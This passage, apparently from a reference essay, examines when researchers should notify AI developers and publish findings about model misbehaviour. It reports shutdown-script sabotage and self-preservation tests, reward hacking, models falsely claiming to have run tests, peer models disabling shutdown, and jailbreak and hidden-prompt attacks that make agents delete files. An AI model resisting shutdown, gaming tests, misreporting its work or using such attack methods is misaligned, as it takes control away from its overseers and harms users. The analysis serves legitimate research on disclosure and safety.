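A paper that covers several companies also ranks them. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker recorded reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In July, FAR.AI ranked four developers' models by resistance to universal jailbreaks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 such jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers may use such figures to choose a supplier. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and has full editorial control over them. It is unclear whether either organisation showed developers their results before publication.

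Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that comparative claims need different handling from a report of a single defect. MLCommons is a group of companies and academics that builds standard tests for AI systems. The team tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

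Maple and colleagues treated each release as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result, and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They published an overall grade for each model but not a breakdown by hazard type, because their measurements were not accurate enough. When they compared their automated judge with human ratings, it had passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. That sample was presumably harder than the full benchmark, since a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses could not have produced an overall unsafe rate of 18.65%. The team plans to publish the detailed comparisons once it can attach margins of error.

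Accuracy matters less in a report of a single defect than in a ranking of companies. If the correct count of edited shutdown scripts is 12 instead of 14, the model still edits shutdown scripts, but a difference of two can decide which company comes last in a ranking.

MLCommons also gives notice earlier than most researchers. Its benchmarking policy aims to tell developers that it will test their systems and to offer them a practice test, while keeping the published results up to date. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which covers MLCommons' general safety benchmark, developers receive a grade report after the official test but cannot see which items their system failed, which keeps the hidden questions out of future training data. If the official grade differs greatly from the practice grade, MLCommons will help the developer find out why.

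The secrecy protects the test, but it also prevents a developer from reproducing a particular failure. Maple and colleagues therefore keep complete records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, who can check a disputed result. Their policy also lets a provider decline publication under some conditions. For these eight models, the only ground was a licence or terms of use that prohibited benchmarking, and no provider had one. This approval right is very narrow because it does not depend on the score.

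Formal notice may still leave some companies better informed than others. Before publication, MLCommons circulated preliminary results to members of its working group and to outside experts. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, whose Gemma 4 was tested, but none is affiliated with DeepSeek, whose model was also tested.

### Notifying four developers about one finding

Suppose the three researchers now run their 200 tasks on one model from each of four developers. They count 14 edited scripts for developer A, 3 for B, 9 for C and 1 for D. They give each company two weeks' notice so that it has time to reproduce its own result.

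| Date in 2027 | What the researchers send |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | Each developer gets its own result, the transcripts, the test code and the description of the method, all at the same hour. The email asks for comments by noon on 12 March and says that the paper will appear on 15 March with or without them. |
| Wednesday 3 March | Any developer that has not acknowledged the email gets it again at a second address. |
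| Wednesday 10 March | All four get a reminder of both dates. |
| Friday 12 March | In the afternoon, all four get the full draft, including the comparison, for information. |
| Monday 15 March | The researchers publish the paper with the answers they have received, or a note of when they wrote and that no answer came. |

The researchers keep the four results separate at first because each company would learn of its rivals' weaknesses from a full draft two weeks before the public did. But then nobody outside the team can check the comparison until the last weekend. Digregorio and colleagues could more easily send everyone the full text because they were not ranking the recipients on a single score.

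C replies on Sunday 14 March, two days late. It points out that in two of its nine cases the script's timestamp changed but the contents did not. The researchers confirm this from their logs and reduce the count to seven. They also have to check the other 18 cases for the same mistake, because otherwise C's complaint would improve only C's score. They find none and publish on time.

If C had instead asked for another two weeks, the researchers would have published as planned and added C's answer, with the date it arrived, to a later version. An error in the shared test code would be more serious because it could affect all four counts. The researchers would then postpone the paper and tell all four developers the new date on the same day.

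Suppose that on Tuesday 9 March B announces that independent researchers saw its model edit the script in only 3 runs out of 200. B has broken no promise, because the researchers asked it only for comments. But journalists will now ask the other companies for their figures, and B's version is the only public one. The researchers should tell A, C and D that the notice period is over and publish within a day or so. They can include the answers they already have and explain that the developers had eight days' notice before B's announcement. They should do much the same if someone at A leaks the result to a newspaper. To keep B quiet, they would have needed it to agree to a mutual embargo before they sent anything, and B might have asked for concessions in return.

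All four developers should get the same period, even though D needs about 600 runs to be fairly confident of seeing one edit and A needs only 42. A company with extra time could investigate the behaviour and prepare its publicity while its rivals were still getting the email to the right person. The published answers would then partly reflect who heard first. Unequal notice can happen by accident. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* first wrote to Anthropic at least 20 days before it reported to OpenAI and Google.

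If one developer has a good reason to need more time, such as a national holiday in the middle of the fortnight, the researchers can extend the period for everyone. If they find an exploitable vulnerability in one company's product, they can report it separately under a security deadline and leave it out of the paper until that deadline passes, so that the other three developers' results don't have to wait for the fix.

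## Whether a propensity finding justifies delaying publication

The three researchers can tell the developer about the edited shutdown scripts and still publish when they choose. An embargo is worse for the model's users, who learn nothing about the behaviour until the embargo ends. Security researchers accept this drawback because of an argument with four premises: publication would help attackers, a fix is coming, the fix will remove the harm, and users lose little by not knowing in the meantime.

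The argument for delaying publication is strong for an ordinary software flaw. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) compares what two schools of moral philosophy recommend in invented security dilemmas. One school judges an action by its results, the other by people's duties and rights. In the simplest case of a vulnerability, both recommend telling the manufacturer before the public. It is much less clear that the argument's premises hold when the finding is that a model deceives, cheats or resists shutdown.

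### Whether publication helps attackers

An attacker who wants an agent to keep a stolen computer running can tell it to. In the earlier example, that order worked in 190 of 200 runs. The attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the model also edits the script unasked in 7% of runs, because the people at risk from that behaviour are the model's own operators.

Reading about a model's deception or reward hacking does not give a stranger access to anyone's system. For example, a coding model might claim in 5% of tasks to have run tests that it never ran, or rewrite the tests so that its faulty code passes. The harm falls on the people who rely on the code.

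In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, give a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They ask whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they would read and understand it, and whether it is enough to act on. Publication most helps attackers who can apply the research but could not have done it themselves. Even they could do little with the rate at which a model misbehaves on office tasks. The framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out technology with an unsafe defect. Most propensity findings are closer to describing such a defect, although Shevlane and Dafoe think their analysis is relevant there too.

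The best reply is that a paper about a tendency also describes the conditions that bring it out, and someone might recreate them on purpose. Suppose the researchers find that one sentence in a task file raises the rate of edited scripts from 7% to 60%. Anyone could put that sentence in a file that other people's agents will read. An attacker could exploit reward hacking more subtly. If a coding agent tends to get past failing tests by the shortest route, the attacker could add a test to a shared project that the agent can pass most easily by deleting a password check.

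This reply justifies withholding the trigger, at least for a time, but not the rate, the outline of the method or the warning to users. *Unvalidated Trust* makes this distinction by publishing cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures, while sharing full transcripts only with the affected providers and, in confidence, with peer reviewers. Reviewers and providers can also receive a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the archive that lets them confirm later that everyone received the same unaltered data.

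Secrecy also works less well for a tendency than for a security flaw. Security researchers delay publication on the assumption that someone else is unlikely to find the same flaw soon. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held unknown vulnerabilities each year. But users can run into a tendency without looking for it. If they gave the model 50 tasks like those in the shutdown test, they would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one edited script. The embargo would mainly keep them from learning that other people had seen the same behaviour.

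### Whether a fix is coming

Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, and Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as one of the main reasons disclosing software flaws tends to favour defenders. They also ask whether a weakness is part of a system's fundamentals or whether a fairly superficial change could remove it. A model's tendency to deceive usually doesn't come from a faulty line of code. The developer may not know which part of the training produced it, or whether the next version will have it.

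AI developers have copied the security practice of delaying publication before, even without a patch to wait for. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that copying it was easy. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several. His comparison leaves out a more basic difference, which is that no vendor could issue a patch to protect people from fake text.

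Developers can reply that they have more options than retraining. They can change the training data or rewards for the next version and add safeguards to the current one in the meantime. For example, they could stop an agent from writing to files that control the computer, or have a second program check whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. Some of these changes might take only days. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a safeguard can reach every customer at once, and Shevlane and Dafoe count such central control in the defenders' favour. By contrast, a patch for ordinary software on a company's computers can take over six months to reach 90% of the machines, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite.

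So a fix may come sooner than the word "retraining" suggests. But to justify an embargo, the developer should be able to name the safeguard and give a date for it. The months of waiting before *Whisper Leak* appeared did not help customers of the providers that never acted. The three researchers might also wait for nothing if the developer replied only that it takes safety seriously and needs 90 days.

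Waiting may even slow the fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a public body that decides how long to keep the flaw secret. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body does best to shorten the secrecy period to speed up the patch. A longer period does not always produce a better patch either. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a study of bug bounties, cites research from 2010 that found actual vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. A published deception rate would plausibly put similar pressure on an AI developer, but all this work concerns software and none of it tested that.

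### Whether the fix removes the harm

Software patches sometimes fail too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. But testers can usually check whether the original attack still works on the patched program.

A fix for a tendency is harder to check because a test can only estimate how often the behaviour still occurs. Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the researchers repeat their 200 runs and see no edited scripts. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a model given 100,000 such tasks a day would edit 1,500 scripts. The retrained model might also behave well on tasks like the ones the researchers sent and badly on others. Deception is especially hard to check, since a lower count could mean that the model lies less or that it lies in ways the test misses.

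Safeguards outside the model are easier to verify. If the operating system blocks all changes to the shutdown script, the model cannot edit it, whatever its tendencies. But the model might still resist shutdown in other ways, such as restarting its unfinished task on a second computer.

A partial fix is still valuable, since reducing the rate from 7% to 0.5% would prevent more than nine-tenths of the edits. But the developer can make that fix after publication as well as before. Delaying the paper helps only if someone could use it to do damage in the meantime, and for most propensity findings it is hard to say who would.

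### What users lose while they wait

Users who hear about an unpatched software flaw can often do little except stop using the program. Those who hear about a model's tendencies usually have more options, and many of them do not depend on the developer:

- If the model resists shutdown, they can put the off switch on a machine it cannot reach.
- If it lies about its work, they can check the logs instead of trusting its summary.
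- If it cheats on tests, they can keep a copy of the tests where it cannot change them and run that copy themselves.

Customers can also choose another model. Gray Swan's tracker recorded reward-hacking rates from under 1% to over 60% across models, so switching could help some customers more than any fix they are likely to get soon.

Arora and colleagues allowed for this kind of self-protection in their model. When some users have a "work-around", the best secret period becomes shorter. But those users can impose costs on users without one, and in some cases the total cost to society rises. The shutdown finding could divide users in a similar way. A bank with a security team could act on it within a day, whereas someone running an agent on a home laptop might never hear of it. That is a reason to write the warning so that the laptop user can use it.

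The strongest reply is that a warning can do harm. Kohno and colleagues imagine a medical implant that adds ten years to patients' lives but has a flaw. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can patch the flaw, but it is certain that nobody will ever exploit it. Patients who hear about it might live in fear or have the implant removed. Someone who judges by results would keep quiet, while someone who starts from the patients' right to informed consent would tell them, even if most would rather not know. Kohno and colleagues do not choose between these answers.

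The implant case resembles many propensity findings because it involves no attacker and no patch. A headline about a model that "resists shutdown" might lead a hospital to drop a tool that was helping its patients. But in the implant case researchers must choose between telling people and never telling them, whereas an embargo only delays publication, and the alarm would probably be just as great a month later. Researchers can reduce that alarm by prominently stating how often the behaviour occurs and under what conditions, and by explaining what users can do. Kohno and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers in a real implant case might work out the wording with healthcare providers. Spending a few days on the wording would be reasonable, but it hardly justifies waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

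### A simple cost model

The premises can be put into a simple model, which is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers. It compares publishing now with publishing after an embargo. All harms and benefits are in the same arbitrary units:

- *a* is the daily misuse harm that publication adds before a fix.
- *u* is the daily harm that warned users avoid before a fix.
- *v* is the daily value of public knowledge in any case, for example to other researchers, regulators and people choosing a model.
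- *F* is the number of days until a fix.
- *D* is the number of days of embargo.

On each day of the embargo before the fix arrives, silence prevents *a* but costs users *u*. There are min(*D*, *F*) such days, meaning whichever of the two numbers is smaller. The public also goes without *v* on every day of the embargo, including any days after the fix. Delay therefore pays only if:

(*a* − *u*) × min(*D*, *F*) > *v* × *D*

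The table gives the left side minus the right, so a positive number means that delay pays.

| Length of embargo | Jailbreak (*a* = 10, *u* = 1, *v* = 1, *F* = 30) | Propensity finding (*a* = 0.5, *u* = 3, *v* = 1, *F* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | +56 | −24.5 |
| 30 days | +240 | −105 |
| 90 days | +180 | −165 |
| 270 days | 0 | −345 |

The best embargo for the jailbreak ends on the day of the fix, day 30. By then it has prevented 270 units of net harm (9 × 30) and lost 30 units of public knowledge, for a gain of 240. Each further day reduces that gain by one unit, so none is left by day 270. Any embargo on the propensity finding produces a net loss, which grows with the length of the embargo.

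If the embargo ends no later than the fix, the condition reduces to *a* > *u* + *v*. The time to a fix therefore determines how long a worthwhile embargo should last, but not whether to start one. For example, the researchers have no more reason to wait if the developer promises to fix the shutdown behaviour in 10 days instead of 30.

The result depends on numbers that people can reasonably dispute. With *u* at 3 and *v* at 1, delay would do more good than harm only if publishing the propensity finding added more than 4 units of misuse harm a day, eight times the figure in the table. A usable trigger could easily add that much. If users could do nothing with the warning, *u* would be zero, but delay would still do a net half a unit of harm a day. It would be justified only if public knowledge were also worth less than half a unit a day.

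The model leaves out an important effect, which is that publicity may speed up the fix, as it seems to with software. Including it requires an estimate of the daily harm done by people who already know the jailbreak. Suppose publication cuts the time to a fix from 30 days to 20. It still adds 180 units of net harm over those 20 days, offset by 30 units of public knowledge over the month. Publishing is then better only if the existing harm exceeds 15 units a day, so that a fix ten days sooner prevents more than the remaining 150. That is possible if criminals are already using the jailbreak widely. For the propensity finding, a faster fix only strengthens the case for publishing.

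The model also assumes that the harms stay constant, the fix works completely and the secret doesn't leak. It has a single date for the fix, although the providers in *Whisper Leak* acted months apart or not at all. It adds up harms to different people as if they could be traded against each other, which anyone who believes in a right to know would reject. It also uses average harms, so it could hide a small chance of a catastrophe. If the three researchers saw even a slight chance that their paper would help someone cause mass casualties, they should not publish just because the average harm is low.

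Finally, the model assumes that the finding is correct and that the AI model stays the same during the embargo. In practice, the developer may spot an error, or may update the AI model, after which nobody could repeat the test.

### A prompt that makes an agent destroy data

Suppose researchers discover a sentence that makes a popular AI agent delete its user's files nearly every time the agent reads it. They were studying the agent's ordinary mistakes, so they might consider this a propensity finding. But if the sentence also works when hidden in an email or a web page, a stranger can use it to destroy other people's data. The finding is then also a vulnerability, which justifies an embargo on the exact wording.

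The cost model supports this. Let *a* be 10 and *v* be 1, as for the jailbreak, but let *u* be 3, because warned users can make backups and take away the agent's permission to delete files. Each day of silence before the fix then gains 6 units compared with full publication.

A partial warning would be better still. The researchers could announce that hidden text can make the agent delete files and explain how to limit the damage, without printing the sentence. Suppose users avoid the same 3 units of harm, the public gets half the usual value, and the hint helps attackers do 1 unit of harm. The warning is then 2.5 units a day better than silence. The main risk is that the hint does more harm than that. If a competent attacker could find the sentence in an afternoon once they knew it existed, the researchers might have to stay silent until the developer had a filter in place. Even then, the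 embargo should last only days or weeks, since the developer can probably block one known sentence quickly.

If the trigger is something people type themselves, such as "tidy up this folder", the researchers should tell the developer and the public on the same day. Secrecy would protect hardly anyone, and users would keep deleting their own files by accident because they wouldn't know the exact wording to avoid.

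### A fine-tuning recipe that produces broad misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose researchers find that fine-tuning a model on 5,000 examples about one narrow subject makes it deceptive and hostile on many unrelated subjects. They have found a method that other people could use to produce such a model, as well as a surprising fact about how models learn.

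If customers can fine-tune the model only through the developer's service, the developer can screen what they upload. Withholding the examples for a few weeks would give the developer time to build and test the screen.

Open-weight models are harder because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so there is no fix to wait for. If the recipe does more harm than good, so that *a* is greater than *u* + *v*, each extra day of delay is beneficial and no publication date is ever right. An embargo would only postpone the harm, so the choice is whether to publish the recipe at all.

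Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with physical locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using a master-key system, which was expensive. Cases like this are partly why they think openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. When a problem has no fix, there is less reason to delay publication temporarily, but there can be more reason to withhold a dangerous detail permanently.

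The recipe may not be very useful to criminals, however. Someone who wants a model to write scams can train it to write scams, and has little use for one that might also turn hostile to its owner. The greater danger is that someone slips the examples into a dataset that other people use for training. But people who fine-tune models in good faith may cause the same problem by accident, and they need to know which kinds of data to avoid. The best course is probably to publish the effect, the kind of data that causes it and a test for detecting it straight away. The researchers can hold back the ready-made examples and give them to developers and to other researchers who want to check the result.

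### A finding about an unreleased model

Some outside researchers test models before release. If the public cannot use the model yet, a warning protects almost no users and a paper helps almost no attackers, so *u* and *a* are both close to zero. That leaves *v*, the general value of the knowledge, which could be large if regulators or future customers are making decisions about the model, but small if the developer is still changing the model and the final version may behave differently.

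Waiting until release can therefore be reasonable. It gives the developer a chance to fix the behaviour before anyone depends on the model, and the researchers a chance to test the version people will use. But the embargo should end no later than release day, because from then on users need the warning. The researchers should also agree on a fallback date in case the release keeps being delayed. They may have little choice about the timing if they signed a contract to get access.

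The case for waiting is weaker if the model can already affect outsiders, whether or not they are customers. Lbath and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked several systems, including Hugging Face's. If researchers find that an unreleased agent tries to break out of its test environment, they should tell the developer immediately. They should also press for a much earlier publication date if the developer keeps running the agent without better containment.

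### Notice without delay

Some researchers have decided that an embargo was pointless and also given the developer no notice. These are separate decisions, and the reasons for one do not always support the other.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested whether companies that sell access to AI models provide the models they advertise. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to simple prompts, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, and used the pattern of answers as a fingerprint. One vendor markets its flagship model as its own, but the model's answers were almost indistinguishable from those of Qwen, an open-weight model. The distance between them was 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a typical distance of 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

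He did not contact the companies before publishing, because he thought the norms of coordinated disclosure did not apply when "publication enables no attack and there is no exploit to patch". Instead, he listed innocent explanations, released the raw data so anyone could check or contest the results, and offered to include substantiated clarifications in later versions.

This is a sound reason not to wait for a fix. It would also apply to most findings about deception, reward hacking and shutdown resistance, although Bruckner studied which model customers receive, not whether it misbehaves. It is a weaker reason for not writing to the vendor at all. Customers may read the result as an accusation, however carefully he words it, and the vendor might have had a simple explanation. His method, using all its prompts and a threshold that makes the two error rates equal, also wrongly rejects 7.3%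 of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of the others.

*ADVERSA* gave developers no notice because the techniques were already well known and the work had therefore found "no novel technical vulnerability". The study tested five harmful requests on three models, with one conversation for each combination. In each of the 15 conversations, another AI model tried to get past the safeguards. Four attempts succeeded, three of them with the first message. Successful approaches included presenting the request as academic research or a security simulation.

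But *ADVERSA* withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they could help attackers. If the wording is too sensitive to make public, it was probably worth sending to the three developers, who could have used it to test their safeguards. Even when a general technique is well known, a particular version of it can still get past safeguards.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar argument about publication itself. Researchers sometimes claim that a risky paper adds little to what is already published. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should instead consider what would happen if everyone in the field made the same decision. The same test applies to notice, because if all researchers assumed that developers already knew about variations on public techniques, developers would hear about very few of them.

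The JailbreakBench team, which built a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, started from much the same premise as *ADVERSA* but made the opposite decision. The team observed that the code for most jailbreaking attacks was already public, but still shared its jailbreaks and results with leading AI companies before publication, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

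Brief notice can be worthwhile even when all four premises of the security argument fail. The developer may catch a factual error, and can start on a safeguard or prepare to answer worried customers. These benefits don't depend on an attacker or a finished fix, but they are modest and justify only a short wait. In the cost model, holding a finished paper on the propensity finding for a week does 24.5 units of harm. The wait is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-ten chance of preventing a mistake that would do 245 units of harm. If the developer reads the draft while the researchers are still checking their references, the notice adds almost no delay.

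Even a week's delay is too long in two situations. The first is when the behaviour is already destroying people's work. Users then need a warning that day, and the full paper can follow once the developer has commented. The second is when the developer is likely to use the notice to suppress the finding. Kohno and colleagues imagine a company that would go to court to block publication and does not intend to fix the flaw. Telling it first would leave users with neither a patch nor a warning. Researchers should have real evidence, such as past threats against other researchers, before they treat a developer this way. If they have it, they can send the developer the paper on the morning it is published.

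## What developers reply and what a reply can show

Notifying the developer is useful mainly because it may know something the researchers don't. The three researchers have their prompts, their logs and a count of 14 edited shutdown scripts in 200 runs. The developer has every version of the model, the instructions its products add and its training records. How much a reply improves the paper depends on how much of this the developer shares and whether outsiders can check it.

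### What only the developer can add

The most basic fact a developer's reply can establish is which version of a model was tested. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. Researchers who had recorded the product as well as the model name could use OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) to work out which version they had tested. If a developer changes a model without announcing it, outsiders have to ask the developer which version they used.

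Outsiders may not see all the instructions either. Products often add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and its contents can change the result. When Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, moved an instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, the OpenAI models it was testing disabled the shutdown script more often. If the three researchers ran their tasks through a consumer app, a hidden line such as "always finish the user's task" could explain some of the 14 edits.

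Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer may hide the full text from users. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the raw reasoning for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the final version of the model and a set-up guide. Their contract required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the resulting post. In the shutdown test, the raw reasoning might show whether the model took the warning as a real order or as part of a puzzle.

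The cause of a behaviour often lies in training, which outsiders can study only if the developer publishes copies of the model from different stages. The makers of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, do this. *Peer preservation in LLMs* tested three of the copies for misbehaviour that keeps another AI model from being shut down. The combined score for four kinds of misbehaviour barely changed between stages (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the score for copying the other model's files to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the score for behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that had measured only the copying would have thought that training was solving the problem.

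### Six kinds of reply

Most replies to a request for comment fall into one of six groups, and a long reply may contain several of them.

| Reply | What would support it | How to print it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Evidence that the message reached someone able to answer | The addresses and dates used, and the time by which no answer had come |
| Acknowledgement | The email itself | The developer received the draft and did not comment on the findings |
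| Factual correction | A log, document or line of code that others can check | Correct the text and credit the developer, or print both versions if the disagreement remains |
| Dispute over the test's realism | A rerun without the unrealistic feature | The exact feature in dispute, with the result of any rerun |
| Counter-evidence | The prompts, model version, settings, number of runs and transcripts | The developer's figures beside the researchers', with the differences in method |
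| Claimed fix | A retest of a named version, on new tasks as well as the old ones | As the developer's claim, with the version and date |

Researchers should not report silence as "declined to comment", which implies that someone read the question and refused to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found reporting channels unreliable, so an unanswered email is poor evidence that a company has no defence.

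A developer's corrections are valuable but one-sided. The developer has good reason to point out that an edit reported as misbehaviour changed only a timestamp, but little reason to mention that the researchers missed three runs in which the model copied its task to a second machine. After accepting a correction, the researchers should therefore look for errors that understate the misbehaviour as well as errors that overstate it.

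The strength of a developer's counter-evidence depends heavily on the number of runs. If the true rate of edits is 7%, a developer that repeats the shutdown test 20 times has a 23% chance of seeing none, so that result would not contradict the researchers' finding. Seeing none in 200 runs would happen by chance about once in two million attempts, so something must differ between the tests. The researchers then need to compare versions, prompts and settings before anyone can decide whose figure applies to ordinary users.

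A developer's reply can also confirm the finding. This is easy to overlook because journalists ask companies to respond to criticism, and a company may answer with a general statement about safety even when its own tests found the same behaviour. Researchers can instead ask directly whether the developer has observed the behaviour, in which version and at what rate.

### Gender Shades and the limits of a fix

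Audits of face analysis software are an early precedent. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph and compared error rates by gender and skin type. The products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, measured how the companies' products had changed after the first audit became public.

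A third study, *Saving Face* (2020), shows how far the improvement reached. It used a set of photographs called CelebSET to measure the gap in gender-classification errors between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Both companies had released updated products after public audits of their performance on this task. Clarifai's gap was 19.10 points, similar to those in the original audit.

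That is good evidence that the two companies' products worked well on the audited task. It is weaker evidence that the audits caused the improvement, because Microsoft and Amazon differ from Clarifai in many other ways. *Saving Face* still found large gaps on tasks other than gender classification, which suggests that a public audit may push companies to fix only what the auditors measured.

If either company had told the auditors that it had fixed the problem, the claim would have been true of gender classification but misleading about the product as a whole. A developer's claim to have fixed its model could be misleading in the same way if the developer had retrained the model only on tasks like those in the shutdown test.

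### Palisade's shutdown tests

On 24 May 2025, Palisade posted a thread on X about a test much like the one the three researchers ran. Models solved simple maths problems one at a time. After the third problem, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. The initial instructions had asked the model to allow the shutdown. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, its o3 in 7 and its o4-mini in 1. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

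When Palisade removed the sentence about allowing shutdown, the number of runs in which o3 interfered with shutdown rose to 79, and codex-mini's rose to 30. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reported that two models from other developers also began to interfere, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. Palisade suspected that training on maths and coding problems had rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. Only OpenAI had the training records to check this for o3.

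It is unclear whether Palisade told OpenAI before posting the thread. Live Science asked OpenAI for comment and had received no answer when it published. This shows only that OpenAI missed one outlet's deadline, and it may still have answered Palisade or someone else.

Critics soon objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model could not both finish the problems and let the machine shut down. Palisade, which had released its data, responded that summer with a fuller write-up and further experiments, in which it rewrote the instructions so that shutdown clearly came first. Resistance fell but did not disappear. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if its task was unfinished. The rate in the original thread was 12%, and the difference arose partly because Palisade had since moved the instruction to the system prompt.

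Palisade also tested whether the models were trying to survive. They resisted shutdown substantially more when told that they would never run again afterwards. Palisade was cautious about this result because the message was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised it as fiction. Palisade could not read o3's private reasoning, so it asked models to explain their behaviour afterwards. Many said they had needed to finish the task, but some misreported the instructions they had received.

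The most detailed counter-evidence came from Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI whose own model Palisade had also tested. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's interpretability team rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning after each shutdown warning. Whenever the model had been told in advance to allow shutdown but failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress.

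The team then told Gemini explicitly that shutdown took priority over everything else. It complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the message added that a newer model would replace it. Given the same wording, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. In a control experiment, the order to shut down came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models again complied every time.

These results are strong evidence that the conflict between instructions caused most of the resistance. The true rate of resistance may still not be zero, since 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance could return in a modified test, and found that its own prompts worked better than Palisade's clarified ones. Palisade found that some of the models it tried still resisted under Google DeepMind's wording.

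The two groups also defined failure differently. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem, even looking through some files before complying. Before any instruction about shutdown was given, Gemini failed in 93% of runs by Google DeepMind's standard and 9% by Palisade's. The gap is mostly due to the difference in definition, so a newspaper that printed the two percentages side by side would wrongly suggest that the findings contradicted each other.

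Palisade and Google DeepMind agree on more than the headlines suggest. Palisade never claimed to have proved a survival drive and, like Google DeepMind, thinks the models were mainly trying to complete their task. Google DeepMind accepts that the original finding points to a legitimate concern, because people who deploy agents cannot foresee every conflict between instructions. It considers this a risk of accidents, not evidence that models pursue their own agenda. Either cause would leave the owner with a computer that won't shut down, but the fix may differ. Clearer instructions may be enough if ambiguity is the cause, whereas a survival drive would probably require retraining the model.

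*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts evidence that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports the claim that future models will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also argues that most of the results for the other twelve models in the formal version of Palisade's study could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a good reason to publish results for the models that behaved well, which a developer would be sure to mention.

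OpenAI or Google could have pointed out the conflict between instructions before the thread appeared, and Palisade could then have included the clearer prompts from the start. But online commenters pointed it out without any inside information. Only access to the model's reasoning had to come from a developer, and for o3 that developer was OpenAI.

### Models that protect other models

The Berkeley and Santa Cruz study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* appeared online in the week of 1 April 2026. In its tests, one AI model assessed another at a fictional company, or managed the files that contained it. The second model would be shut down if the first did its job faithfully, and the first had no instruction to prevent this. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the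 records described good relations with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical.

Kahn includes no comment from the developers on the study, and it is unclear whether they had notice of it. He does report related earlier research from Google DeepMind, published in March, which found that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts no longer stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and that businesses hardly ever use such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, replied that her prompts contained no such language.

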